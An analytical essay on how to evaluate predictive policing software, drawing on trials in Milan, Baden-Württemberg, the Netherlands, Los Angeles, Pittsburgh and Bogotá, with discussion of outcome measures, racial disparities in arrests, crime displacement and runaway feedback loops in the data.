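Officers can also do more with a forecast about a known group than with a prediction box, which shows them only where to drive. With a KeyCrime report, for example, they might watch pharmacies in one neighbourhood around closing time for two men on a certain motorcycle.

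The effect on arrests is also easier to measure. Police in Milan either solved a robbery or didn't, so every case provided some information. When a patrol prevents a burglary, there is no crime to record, so researchers have to estimate how many burglaries would have happened without it. For these reasons, the good result in Milan is weak evidence that forecasts improve ordinary patrol.

Chicago's officers may also have used their list to solve crimes, but with much less evidence. KeyCrime starts with evidence from robberies that a group has already committed. The Chicago list named people because of whom they had been arrested with, which is no evidence that they shot anyone. An increase in arrests is therefore harder to count as a success in Chicago, especially as the model had flagged these people as potential victims.

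### Baden-Württemberg: burglary alerts

Police in Baden-Württemberg tried using PRECOBS to place patrols. This commercial program predicts near repeats (burglaries that follow soon after another one nearby). If a new burglary resembles those that led to near repeats in the past, the program proposes an alert, which a police analyst can accept or reject. If the analyst accepts it, officers patrol more within 500 metres of the burglary, usually for seven days.

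The first pilot ran in the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe police areas from October 2015 to April 2016, and a Max Planck Institute evaluated it without a control group. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023) summarises the results. Near repeats made up a smaller share of burglaries in the targeted areas than in earlier years, and alerts that received more police work tended to have fewer follow-on burglaries. The evaluators still concluded that the benefit was uncertain, and this conclusion helped persuade the police to let the licence lapse at the end of 2016.

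That caution was justified. Comparing the pilot with earlier years assumes that nothing else was changing, but burglary was falling across much of Europe. Germany recorded 167,136 home burglaries in 2015 and 116,540 in 2017. Comparing strong and weak responses assumes that how hard officers worked on an alert did not depend on the risk of another burglary. If they worked hardest where they thought the burglars were still active, the comparison would hide a real benefit. If they did more when they had time to spare, quiet weeks could look like successful policing, as in the Los Angeles regression.

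The police tested PRECOBS again from August 2017 to June 2018, and this time the researchers randomised for part of the period. Once an analyst had accepted an alert, a web application randomly either passed it on to local officers or withheld it. This let the researchers check the earlier findings without relying on either assumption.

The raw results were mixed. Among alerts that the program generated automatically, 82 percent of those passed on had no follow-on burglary, compared with 67 percent of the silent ones. Among alerts that analysts created themselves, just outside the program's target areas, the figures were 73 percent for those passed on and 84 percent for the silent ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

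Gerstner and Dohse then adjusted for other factors, including the amount of police patrolling and the distance to a major road. After this adjustment, passing on an alert reduced follow-on burglaries by an average of 0.29, a statistically significant result. They describe the effect as very moderate, but it is large relative to the roughly 0.42 follow-on burglaries per silent alert. A reduction of roughly 70 percent would be about five times the average in Braga and Weisburd's hot-spot tests.

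The adjustment for patrol is a reason to doubt this figure. Alerts are supposed to prevent burglary mainly by increasing patrol, so holding patrol constant removes part of the effect the trial was meant to measure. The adjustment can also introduce bias, because police send more patrols to an area after a follow-on burglary. The unadjusted comparison avoids both problems, and it was inconclusive.

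Even if the estimate is right, the alerts used a lot of police time. Officers in Stuttgart spent about 79 hours on each one. If each of those alerts prevented 0.29 burglaries, preventing one burglary took around 270 officer-hours. Gerstner and Dohse question whether the many analyst-created alerts and the heavy use of officers in Stuttgart were worthwhile.

### The Netherlands: each team against its own past

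The Dutch police built their own tool, the Crime Anticipation System. It divides an area into squares of 125 by 125 metres and marks the 3 percent with the highest predicted risk. In Amsterdam, where the police developed it, 13.5 percent of home burglaries fell in the marked squares. That is 4.5 times the share expected if the squares were chosen at random, though choosing them from a map of past burglaries would also do better than chance.

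*Predictive policing: lessen voor de toekomst* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017) evaluated a pilot in four police teams elsewhere in the country from October 2015 to February 2016. The original plan was to compare these teams with others that did not have the system. The researchers instead compared each team with itself a year earlier, because places differ in population, buildings and economy, which change slowly. The pilot areas showed no significant improvement in crime.

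A comparison with the previous year assumes that nothing else affecting crime changed in between. That was unlikely in 2015, when a national reorganisation of the Dutch police was merging local teams and giving many officers new colleagues and a partly new area. Mali and colleagues recognised that other factors could have affected the results, and did not claim to prove any effect. They could have reduced the problem by comparing the change in the pilot teams with the change in other teams over the same year, as RAND did in Shreveport. This would have cancelled out stable differences between places and any change that affected all the teams equally.

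The evaluation is more informative about how the teams used the forecasts. Local analysts were supposed to work out why a square was at risk and suggest what to do about it. They mostly added details of past burglaries, which confirmed the forecast but gave officers no ideas beyond extra patrol. The analysts did this partly because they distrusted the forecasts, even though they generally found them unsurprising.

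The team in Groningen tried to move more officers to the late shift, when the risk of burglary was highest. The planners refused to break the rules on working hours, even though senior management had given permission, and officers cited staff regulations to avoid the change. So the forecasts had little influence on when officers worked, one of the main things they were meant to improve.

The police went ahead with the system anyway. *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (DutchNews, May 2017) reported that they planned to introduce it nationwide by the end of the year because the trials in Amsterdam had been so successful. They used it until December 2025, when they began to phase it out after an internal evaluation, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry does not include the evaluation's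 findings.

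## Which outcomes should an evaluation measure?

An evaluation should judge a forecasting tool mainly by the amount of crime across the whole area it could affect, and by the burden it puts on the people there. Forecast accuracy, patrol time and arrests can help explain a result, but all three can rise without crime falling.

### Forecast accuracy

Because marking more ground raises the hit rate, researchers often adjust it using the predictive accuracy index, which divides the share of crime captured by the share of area marked:

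$$\text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

Here $n$ is the number of crimes in the marked area, $N$ is the number in the whole district, $a$ is the size of the marked area and $A$ is the size of the district. Boxes placed at random would score about 1 on average.

In their silent tests, Mohler and colleagues report an index of 85.2 for the algorithm in Maidstone but only 3.5 in Southwest Los Angeles:

$$\frac{9.76\%}{0.1145\%} \approx 85.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{4.67\%}{1.325\%} \approx 3.5$$

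The algorithm was the same, and its hit rate was only about twice as high in Maidstone as in Southwest. Most of the gap in the index comes from the size of the districts. Both maps had twenty boxes, but Maidstone covers 393 square kilometres and Southwest covers 34. If all of Maidstone's crime happened within 34 square kilometres, redrawing the boundary to leave out the rest would lower the index from 85 to about 7, even though the same boxes would contain the same crimes.

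The index can therefore make a weaker method look stronger. The Maidstone analyst did worse than the algorithm there but still scored 59.6, about 17 times the algorithm's score in Southwest. Mohler and colleagues warn against comparing regions, which also differ in the crimes they count, and recommend comparing methods within one region. By that standard, the algorithm did better in Southwest, where it predicted 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst, than in Maidstone, where it predicted 1.4 times as much.

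Even within one city, the index depends on how many boxes the map marks. A force could usually raise its score by marking only its busiest corner, but most crime would then fall outside the marked area. Fitzpatrick and colleagues avoided this problem in Pittsburgh by plotting the share of crime captured against the share of the city marked, so police could see how much crime the map captured for the area they were able to patrol.

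They used these curves to compare ten methods of forecasting serious violent crime on past data. When the marked area was up to 3 percent of the city, about as much as police can patrol, simply counting each square's crimes over the previous 12 months did best. It beat neural networks and two relatives of PredPol's aftershock model, although all ten methods did about equally well when the marked area was very small. The Los Angeles trial lacked a comparison close to this one, which covers a different city and type of crime.

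### Relative and absolute gains

A large percentage improvement in accuracy can be a tiny improvement in practice. Saunders and colleagues give an invented example in which a model goes from correctly identifying 1 future killer per 100,000 people to identifying 6. That is a 500 percent improvement, but police would still have to work with 100,000 people to reach 6 killers. Saunders and colleagues add that the better model would miss nearly 99.5 percent of killers. That figure seems implausible, because it implies about 1,200 killers in one city in a year, roughly three times Chicago's annual homicide count. The contrast between the relative and absolute gains doesn't depend on it.

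In Southwest, the algorithm's lead of 26 crimes over 117 days works out to about one extra crime predicted every four or five days. The algorithm marked forty boxes a day, and only about one crime occurred for every hundred boxes marked. The ratio of 2.2 is useful for choosing between methods, but a police chief also needs the absolute numbers to see how much crime patrols could prevent.

### Patrol time

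Records of patrol time show whether a forecast changed what officers did. In Pittsburgh, the police aimed for 45 minutes of patrol per hot spot per day and delivered 35.5. The control hot spots also got 1.9 proactive patrols a week, compared with 12.9 at the treated ones. These figures help readers interpret the crime result, because they show that the treated hot spots were compared with places that got a little proactive patrol rather than none.

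More patrol time in the boxes is not a benefit in itself, since officers could have spent that time elsewhere. It is also hard to measure when officers record it themselves, as they did in Los Angeles. Mohler and colleagues suggest that later studies use satellite tracking in the cars, which would also show where officers go outside the boxes.

### Why arrests are ambiguous

A change in arrests after a police force adopts a tool is hard to interpret. Arrests may rise because officers are catching more of the people who commit serious crimes, because they are noticing minor offences, such as drug possession, that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, or because more officers are stopping more people in the same places. Arrests may fall because patrols deterred crime or because officers gave more warnings instead.

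Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, noted in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) that arrest data can include wrongful arrests and leave out every crime that did not lead to an arrest. She added that a forecast may lead police to observe more crime and make more arrests without preventing any crime. Arrests were a better measure in Milan, where each one solved a robbery that the police already knew about.

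Arrests would have been a useless measure of success in Pittsburgh. Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols of the treated hot spots or in the 30 minutes after each patrol. Two were for minor drug offences, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Violent crime was lower at these hot spots despite the few arrests. The arrest count is more useful as evidence about the burden of the patrols, since it suggests that they did not lead to many arrests for petty offences.

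### Arrests by ethnic group in Los Angeles

Evaluators can also use arrests to check whether a tool burdens some groups more than others. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler tested this with data from the Los Angeles trial. Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol. The table adds up their counts for the three divisions. North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days, so its algorithm figures are scaled up.

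| Group | Whole divisions, analyst's map | Whole divisions, algorithm's map | Inside boxes, analyst's map | Inside boxes, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,245 | 2,164 | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 2,470 | 2,447 | 67 | 112 |
| White | 755 | 714 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 5,470 | 5,325 | 169 | 326 |

Brantingham and colleagues compared each group's share of arrests under the two maps within each division, then combined the results. They found no significant difference for whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

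The result for whole divisions is fairly informative. The published counts imply that the odds of an arrested person being Black were about 2 percent higher on algorithm days, with a 95 percent interval from 7 percent lower to 11 percent higher. The result for the boxes is much less informative. The odds there were about 35 percent higher, with an interval from 13 percent lower to roughly double, so the data are compatible with a large disparity.

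Comparing each group's share of arrests also cannot detect a change that affects every group in the same proportion. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm's map while the divisions' total arrests barely changed, so the map seems to have changed where officers made arrests more than how many they made. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to more crime in the algorithm's boxes, and report that arrests per crime were the same or lower.

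The crime counts behind that last claim are hard to reconcile with the trial's. They include 714 crimes in Foothill's algorithm boxes, but the trial recorded only 22 burglaries and vehicle crimes there, and these offences made up more than half of all reported crime in Los Angeles. The larger number may cover a longer period. The trial's counts still support the explanation, because the algorithm's boxes had nearly twice as many of the targeted crimes as the analysts' boxes.

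A more basic objection is that the comparison condition may be just as skewed. If the analysts' maps already led officers to arrest Black and Latino people more often than their offending would justify, the experiment would show no difference between those maps and an algorithm that did the same. Brantingham and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their analysis whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches. By their figures, Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in an average year, and only 1.6 percent are arrests.

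### Comparing predicted places with and without patrol

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023) makes a comparison that partly avoids this objection. The study covers an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes the software used for its daytime map, which changed the boxes officers received. The software kept calculating the old map in the background, so Jabri could compare the old map's boxes from before and after officers stopped receiving that map.

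The boxes that dropped off the map may have differed from those that stayed, so Jabri adjusted for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crime and changes over time in each district. When officers received the map, serious crime was lower by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes, against an average of 9.3. This is a reduction of about 30 percent, though the 95 percent interval runs from almost zero to more than 60 percent. Crime also fell across each box and the eight squares around it combined, so there was no sign that it had moved to the neighboring squares.

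Nobody recorded where officers patrolled. Jabri cites an increase in calls about gunfire as indirect evidence that they went to the boxes, reasoning that residents may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby and that officers may hear shots themselves. But the increase could also mean there was more gunfire, so this evidence is weak.

The map appears to have widened the racial gap in arrests. Jabri estimates that it reduced arrests for serious violent crime by about 82 percent for white people and about 8 percent for Black people. The difference between these reductions was not quite significant inside the boxes (p = 0.085) but was significant when Jabri included the surrounding squares (p = 0.019). Black people also made up a disproportionate share of the extra arrests in traffic incidents (p = 0.047), where officers have more discretion. The effect on arrests for serious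 property crime did not clearly differ by race.

This evidence is only suggestive. Arrests in any one box were rare, and the interval for violent-crime arrests of Black people includes both a large fall and a large rise. None of the four comparisons between Black and white arrests would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The gap in violent-crime arrests also came mainly from fewer arrests of white people, which could mean that patrols deterred white offenders more or that officers treated Black and white people differently.

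Jabri's findings and those from Los Angeles can both be true. If sending officers to marked boxes widens the racial gap in arrests regardless of how the boxes are chosen, comparing an algorithm's boxes with an analyst's would not reveal it. An evaluation of burdens therefore needs to compare the algorithm's boxes with ordinary patrol as well as with the existing map.

Researchers can also measure burden before any arrests are made, by counting how often a tool marks the places where different groups live. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, did this for PredPol. Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University told the National Academies workshop that the most heavily targeted areas had more Black or Latino residents than their jurisdictions overall. These counts measure exposure to police attention, but not what officers did when they arrived.

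### Recorded crime and what victims report

Most evaluations measure crime with police records, which leave out unreported crime. The omission matters less when reporting is the same in both groups. Mohler and colleagues make this argument for Los Angeles, where both maps covered the same divisions.

Underreporting matters more if the programme changes people's willingness to report crime. Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 crimes and residents report 20 percent of them, so the police record 200. If a programme cuts crime to 900 but better relations with the police raise reporting to 23 percent, the police will record 207. Charlotte Gill of George Mason University called this the "crime reporting sensitivity effect" at the National Academies workshop. Patrols can also change the records directly when officers come across offences themselves.

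Surveys of residents can check whether a programme changed how often people report crimes. During a policing experiment in Bogotá, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, surveyed about 24,000 people about the crimes they had experienced and whether they had reported them. Official records seemed to contain only about a fifth of all crimes, partly because victims of most crimes had to file a formal report at a police station. But the survey gave no sign that the programme had changed reporting, which made the comparison based on police records more credible.

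A survey is a poor substitute for police records when effects may spread widely. The Bogotá survey covered 2,399 streets, while police records covered all 136,984.

### How displacement changed the result in Bogotá

The Bogotá experiment shows how much a conclusion can depend on where researchers count crime, although it did not test forecasting software. The researchers identified 1,919 streets with moderate to high crime and randomly chose 756 to receive more patrol for eight months in 2016. Patrol time on those streets rose from 92 minutes a day to 169. The city also randomly assigned 201 streets to extra cleaning and lighting repairs, and 75 streets received both programmes.

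Displacement is especially misleading when crime moves into the control group. Suppose two groups of streets would each have 100 crimes without extra patrols, and patrols move 10 crimes from the treated group to the control group. The treated streets would then have 90 crimes and the control streets 110, so the patrols would appear to have reduced crime by 18 percent even though they prevented none. Blattman and colleagues therefore separated control streets within 250 metres of a treated street from those farther away, and used the distant ones as the main comparison.

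Their best estimate is that the two programmes prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets. But after adding the effects on nearby streets, they estimated that crime across the whole city increased by about 800, or 2 percent. Nearly 78,000 other streets were within 250 metres of the experimental ones, so the estimated increase there was about one crime for every 85 streets over eight months, too small to notice by looking at a single street.

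The 90 percent interval for the citywide total includes zero, so the experiment does not show that the programmes increased crime. The experiment gives better evidence against a large benefit. In the published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman and colleagues rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 percent.

Ordinary significance tests would have overstated the certainty of these results. Many high-crime streets are close together in the city centre, so almost any random draw would put a treated street near most of the controls there. Blattman and colleagues estimate that this made the streets more like dozens of clusters than thousands of independent units. They therefore simulated the random assignment thousands of times and checked how often chance alone produced differences as large as those observed.

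Bogotá's result conflicts with the wider hot-spot research, which has more often found that nearby streets benefit. Part of the reason may be that earlier studies were small and did not look far enough from the hot spots. Blattman and colleagues report that the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and that some measured spillovers only within a block or two. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, makes a similar criticism and adds that few studies have looked for displacement in time. Crime may also move more easily in Bogotá than in most US cities.

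Statisticians are still working out how best to measure these effects. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) re-analyses the Bogotá data, and *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) re-analyses data from a similar trial in Medellín that treated 384 of 967 hot spots.

### Costs and the seriousness of crimes

A total crime count gives a stolen phone the same weight as a murder. In Bogotá, the estimated citywide change was 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, although neither change was significant on its own.

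Weighting each crime by its cost could reverse the conclusion. Mohler and colleagues use costs to society ranging from about $3,800 for a theft from a vehicle to $11,400 for a car theft. Fitzpatrick and colleagues value the 24 violent crimes prevented in Pittsburgh at $3.4 million, or about $142,000 each. At those US prices, Bogotá's extra property crimes would cost at most about $11 million, while the reduction in violent crime would save about $25 million. US prices may not apply to Bogotá, and the crime estimates are very uncertain, but the example shows why evaluators should report serious crimes separately.

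Uncertainty in the crime counts also makes cost-benefit estimates uncertain. The Pittsburgh patrols cost less than $300,000, which is cheap if they reduced crime, but the rough interval for their effect includes no reduction. The estimate of benefits also leaves out any harm to residents from more frequent contact with police.

### Ranking outcomes before a trial

Evaluators should decide which outcomes matter most before they see any results. If a tool has no effect and researchers test eight independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold, they have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one significant result. Choosing the main outcome afterwards makes it easy to mistake that result for evidence that the tool works.

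For a place-based forecast meant to prevent crime, a sensible ranking would be:

| Role in the evaluation | Outcome | What to decide in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of benefit | Targeted crimes across the area that patrols could affect, with serious crimes also reported separately | The boundary, the crime types and the smallest reduction worth having |
| Limit on harm | Stops, searches and arrests, in total and by group | The increase that would end the programme even if crime fell |
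| Check on the records | Crimes that residents describe in a survey | How large a change in reporting would cast doubt on the main result |
| Value for money | Officer hours, software and analysts' time | The price placed on each type of crime |
| Explanation of the result | Forecast accuracy and patrol time | The least patrol that would count as a fair test |

The main outcome should depend on the tool's purpose. Redmiles recommends that the measure of success match what the tool predicts. For software like Milan's, which predicts the next robbery by a particular group, the measure could be the share of robberies solved.

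The main difficulty with this ranking is that districtwide crime counts have low statistical power, as in Los Angeles. Counting crime in a smaller zone around the boxes, as Jabri did, can help but may miss crime that moves outside that zone. If neither measure gives the trial a reasonable chance of detecting a plausible effect, it is better to run a silent test of accuracy and state that this does not measure crime prevention.

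Rules fixed in advance can still be bad. Blattman and colleagues had planned to ignore displacement if its p-value was above 0.1. In some of their tests the p-value was almost exactly 0.1, so a slightly different result would have removed the estimated 800 extra crimes from their main analysis. They later concluded that the rule was a mistake, because an effect can be too uncertain to pass such a test and still be large enough to cancel the benefit. It would have been better to include nearby streets whatever the p-value.

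Evaluators also need to decide what to do if the outcomes conflict. Taken at face value, Jabri's estimates show that serious crime fell by 30 percent and the racial gap in arrests widened. Whether that fall in crime justifies the wider gap is a value judgment that no statistical test can settle. Gill recommends involving residents before a force buys or deploys a tool. Residents could then also help set the limit on harm before anyone knows whether the tool has exceeded it.

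## Does acting on forecasts spoil the data used to judge them?

Acting on forecasts can distort the data used to judge them in two opposite directions. Patrols can prevent the predicted crime, making a good forecast look wrong, or uncover offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, making a poor forecast look right. Both are forms of feedback contamination, in which people who act on a tool's output distort the data used to train or judge it. The evidence that recording these extra offences can make forecasts badly wrong comes mainly from simulations. It is strongest for offences that officers find themselves, such as drug possession, and much weaker for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report.

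The same thing happens in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that flags patients likely to return soon after discharge. If staff give a flagged patient extra follow-up care and the patient stays well, a useful forecast is recorded as an error. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because another model predicts death, and the patient dies, the forecast counts as correct whether or not treatment would have worked.

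### When patrol prevents the predicted crime

In Southwest Los Angeles, the algorithm's hit rate was 4.7 percent in the silent test (46 of 986 crimes) and 3.9 percent when officers patrolled its boxes (38 of 981). Mohler and colleagues present this drop as what patrols should produce, but they do not test whether it could be due to chance. If patrols had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear nearly 40 percent of the time, so the drop is not statistically distinguishable from chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.0. Reliably detecting a drop of this size would take about ten times as many days.

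The analyst's hit rate was about the same with patrol (2.2 percent) as without it (2.1 percent). Mohler and colleagues take this as a sign that patrolling the analyst's boxes had little effect, but the rates are based on 21 and 20 crimes, too few to tell whether it did.

The algorithm outperformed the analysts even when police patrolled the predicted boxes. Its hit rate was 6.4 percent against the analysts' 3.2 in Foothill, 3.4 against 1.6 in North Hollywood, and 3.9 against 2.2 in Southwest. Half an hour of patrol per box is probably not enough to reverse a lead that large. The patrols' effect on the data would matter more if the two methods had similar hit rates, or if police prevented most of the predicted crime.

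Jabri's study of PredPol gives better evidence of this distortion. If serious crime in the boxes really was about 30 percent lower when officers received the map, judging the forecasts only by crime in the patrolled boxes would have underrated them by that much.

Prevention also affects the next forecast. The aftershock model has no information about patrols, so it scores a square that is quiet because of a police car the same as one that is quiet by itself. If patrols work well enough, the square could drop off the map, the patrols would leave, and crime could return. Engineers call this a balancing loop because it pushes the system back towards where it started. Using a year of training data slows this, since a few quiet weeks barely change a square's score.

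### When patrol uncovers crime

A change in policing can greatly increase recorded crime. *Human in the Loop*, a doctoral dissertation (Isaac, 2018), describes what happened when New York's police began to focus on minor offences. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Officers who policed public housing made none of these arrests in 1994 and 3,769 in 2003. Marijuana use is very unlikely to have risen twentyfold, so software trained on the later records would have learned mostly where police had been looking.

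In 2016 Isaac and the statistician Kristian Lum tested this concern in *To predict and serve?*, using records from Oakland, California. To estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-metre square without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the census.

The estimated drug users were spread across most of the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few areas. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as elsewhere. Both areas have mostly non-white, low-income populations.

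Lum and Isaac then ran the published version of PredPol's algorithm on the police records. It reproduced the pattern in the records, and Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar across groups. This part of the simulation included no feedback, so the disparity came from records that were already skewed.

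The study modeled feedback by assuming a 20 percent chance each day that officers would discover additional crime in a targeted square. As those discoveries were added to the training data, the software's predicted odds of crime in the targeted squares rose further and further above those in the other squares. The Markup points out that the study did not examine any predictions PredPol had issued, so it shows only what the algorithm could do with such data.

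### The reply that victims report most crime

In its defence, PredPol said that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Brantingham and colleagues add that most place-based tools use crimes such as burglary and robbery, which the public usually reports. They argue that if those tools create a loop, it sends police towards places where residents are already calling for help. They accept that pessimism may be warranted if a force trains its software on arrests or on offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

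Lum answers several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data included reports of drug crime that did not lead to an arrest, and Lum considers it very similar to the data PredPol uses. Lum thinks users' home addresses are a reasonable guide to where the offences happen, because about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession and people mostly use drugs indoors. The feedback result does not depend on this estimate of where offences happen, because extra discoveries in targeted squares would distort even a perfect set of records.

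Lum's last point is right, but the comparison with PredPol's usual data is unconvincing. People who buy or use drugs rarely call the police about it, so officers generate a large share of drug records, whether or not they make an arrest. Burglary victims usually have a reason to call, if only to claim on insurance. The Oakland simulation is therefore good evidence about forecasting drug crime but weak evidence about forecasting burglary. Forecasting drug crime is not purely hypothetical, since the National Institute of Justice included it in a 2016 forecasting competition.

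### Why patrol drifts towards one district

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show mathematically how the loop works. Their model has one officer and two districts, A and B. A visit to A has a 10 percent chance of turning up a crime, and a visit to B has an 11 percent chance. An urn holds one ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day follows the same steps:

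1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district that matches its colour.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.
3. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

Ensign and colleagues want each district to get the same share of patrol as it has of crime. District B should therefore get 11 visits out of every 21, or 52.4 percent. If $b$ is the share of black balls in the urn, the expected share of new balls that are black is

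$$\frac{0.11\,b}{0.11\,b + 0.10\,(1-b)}$$

When the urn is evenly split, this gives 52.4 percent, which is correct. But once 52.4 percent of the balls are black, the same formula gives 54.8 percent, and at 54.8 percent it gives 57.1 percent. New records are always more lopsided than the old ones because the officer finds more crime per visit to B and also visits B more often as a result of earlier finds, so in the long run B gets all the patrols.

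If the two districts have equal crime, the urn doesn't tend towards the correct mix either. An urn that starts with 60 black balls and 40 red ones will probably settle at between 50 and 70 percent black, even though the correct share is 50 percent, so the software doesn't correct the error in the old records.

The drift can be very slow, however. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper and ignores chance, an urn starting with ten balls of each colour would take about 37 years to reach 60 percent black and nearly 800 years to reach two-thirds. With districts this similar, chance finds in the first few months would matter far more than the drift.

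The drift is faster if the districts differ more and if the software discards old records, as real tools do. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's data for the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime. The urn started with 609 balls for one area and 379 for the other, and each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100 percent.

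### How down-weighting corrects the drift

The correction is to count a discovery for less if it comes from a heavily patrolled district. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball, and records the crime only if that ball is the other colour. If 90 percent of the balls are black, the officer will record only 10 percent of the crimes found in B but 90 percent of those found in A. Over 100 days, the expected numbers are:

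| District | Days patrolled | Crimes discovered | Share recorded | Crimes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.90 |
| B | 90 | 9.9 | 10% | 0.99 |

Recorded crimes are now in the ratio 10 to 11, matching the true crime rates. This holds for any split of the patrol. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of red and black balls, the expected number of records per day is $a \times 0.10 \times b$ for A and $b \times 0.11 \times a$ for B. Both contain $a \times b$, so the patrol shares cancel out of the ratio.

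In this example the officer discards more than 80 percent of the discoveries. A force could instead keep them all and weight each one by the inverse of the chance of a patrol in its district, as survey researchers do when they sample some groups more than others. The results would still be noisy, because a few discoveries from rarely patrolled districts would count heavily. When Ensign and colleagues applied their correction to a simulation of PredPol, the predictions centred on the right ratio but still fluctuated a lot.

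The correction also works only if every district has some chance of being patrolled. The Los Angeles software did not meet this condition because it always marked the highest-scoring squares. Officers discover nothing in squares they never visit, and no weighting can make up for the missing data.

### What victims' reports change

Ensign and colleagues also added reports from residents, which reach the police wherever the officer goes. They conclude that reports weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it. Their formula shows how much the reports help. For the districts with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, it gives these long-run results:

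| Share of new records that officers discover | Share of patrol that goes to B |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% (correct) |
| 33% | 53.6% |
| 82% | 62.4% |
| 98% | 91.0% |
| All | 100% |

The runaway result therefore occurs only when nearly all the data come from officers. When a third does, the patrol allocation is only about one percentage point off. The error is larger where crime rates differ more. For the two busiest areas of Oakland, giving reports and discoveries equal weight would send 59.9 percent of patrol to the busier one, when the correct share would be 56.7 percent. This largely supports Brantingham and colleagues' argument about burglary, though Ensign and colleagues found that simulated PredPol seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

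The formula assumes that victims report crime at the same rate everywhere and that patrols do not change how often they report it, but neither assumption is quite true. Isaac cites a study of 26 large US cities in which 10 percent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.5 percent higher reporting rate for household thefts. Police conduct can also reduce reporting. Another study estimated that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat Frank Jude.

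Unequal reporting can bias a forecast even without a feedback loop. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 40 in one and 20 in the other. The software will rate the first district as twice as risky. A silent test will not reveal the mistake, because it scores the forecast against the same kind of reports.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated this problem for Bogotá (summarised in Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*). They generated artificial crimes to match how often residents of each district said they had been victims, then deleted some to match how often victims there reported crime. They trained an aftershock-type model and a simple moving average on the remaining crimes. Both predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the true level of crime. Down-weighting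 officers' discoveries would not have helped, because the data contained none.

### A simulation of Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues used recorded crime in Baltimore to compare an aftershock model like PredPol's with two ordinary hot-spot maps. One map used the past month's crime, and the other started with a year of crime. Both maps used kernel density estimation, which spreads each crime over the surrounding streets and adds up the results.

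The simulation covered 300 days from January 2019. Each day, a method placed 40 or 400 officers, depending on the scenario, in the city's neighbourhoods. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75 percent chance, and so on. The detected crimes then went into the data for the next day's forecast. In half of the scenarios, residents also reported 40 percent of crimes. Half of the scenarios included all crimes, and the other half included only aggravated assaults. The researchers ran each of the eight scenarios 20 times.

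They measured bias by comparing how many officers different neighbourhoods received, both in total and relative to each neighbourhood's crime. The table shows in how many of the eight scenarios each kind of bias tended to grow.

| Kind of bias | Aftershock model | Past-month map | Past-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policing across all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Gap between Black and white neighbourhoods, relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
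| Gap between Black and white neighbourhoods, in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Hot-spot maps had feedback loops too, so a force cannot avoid the problem by going back to a simpler map. The aftershock model's bias grew in more scenarios, but the model started out better. Averaged over the 300 days, it had the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six of the eight scenarios and led officers to detect the most crime in seven. By the last day, however, officers using the year-long map were detecting the most crime in six scenarios.

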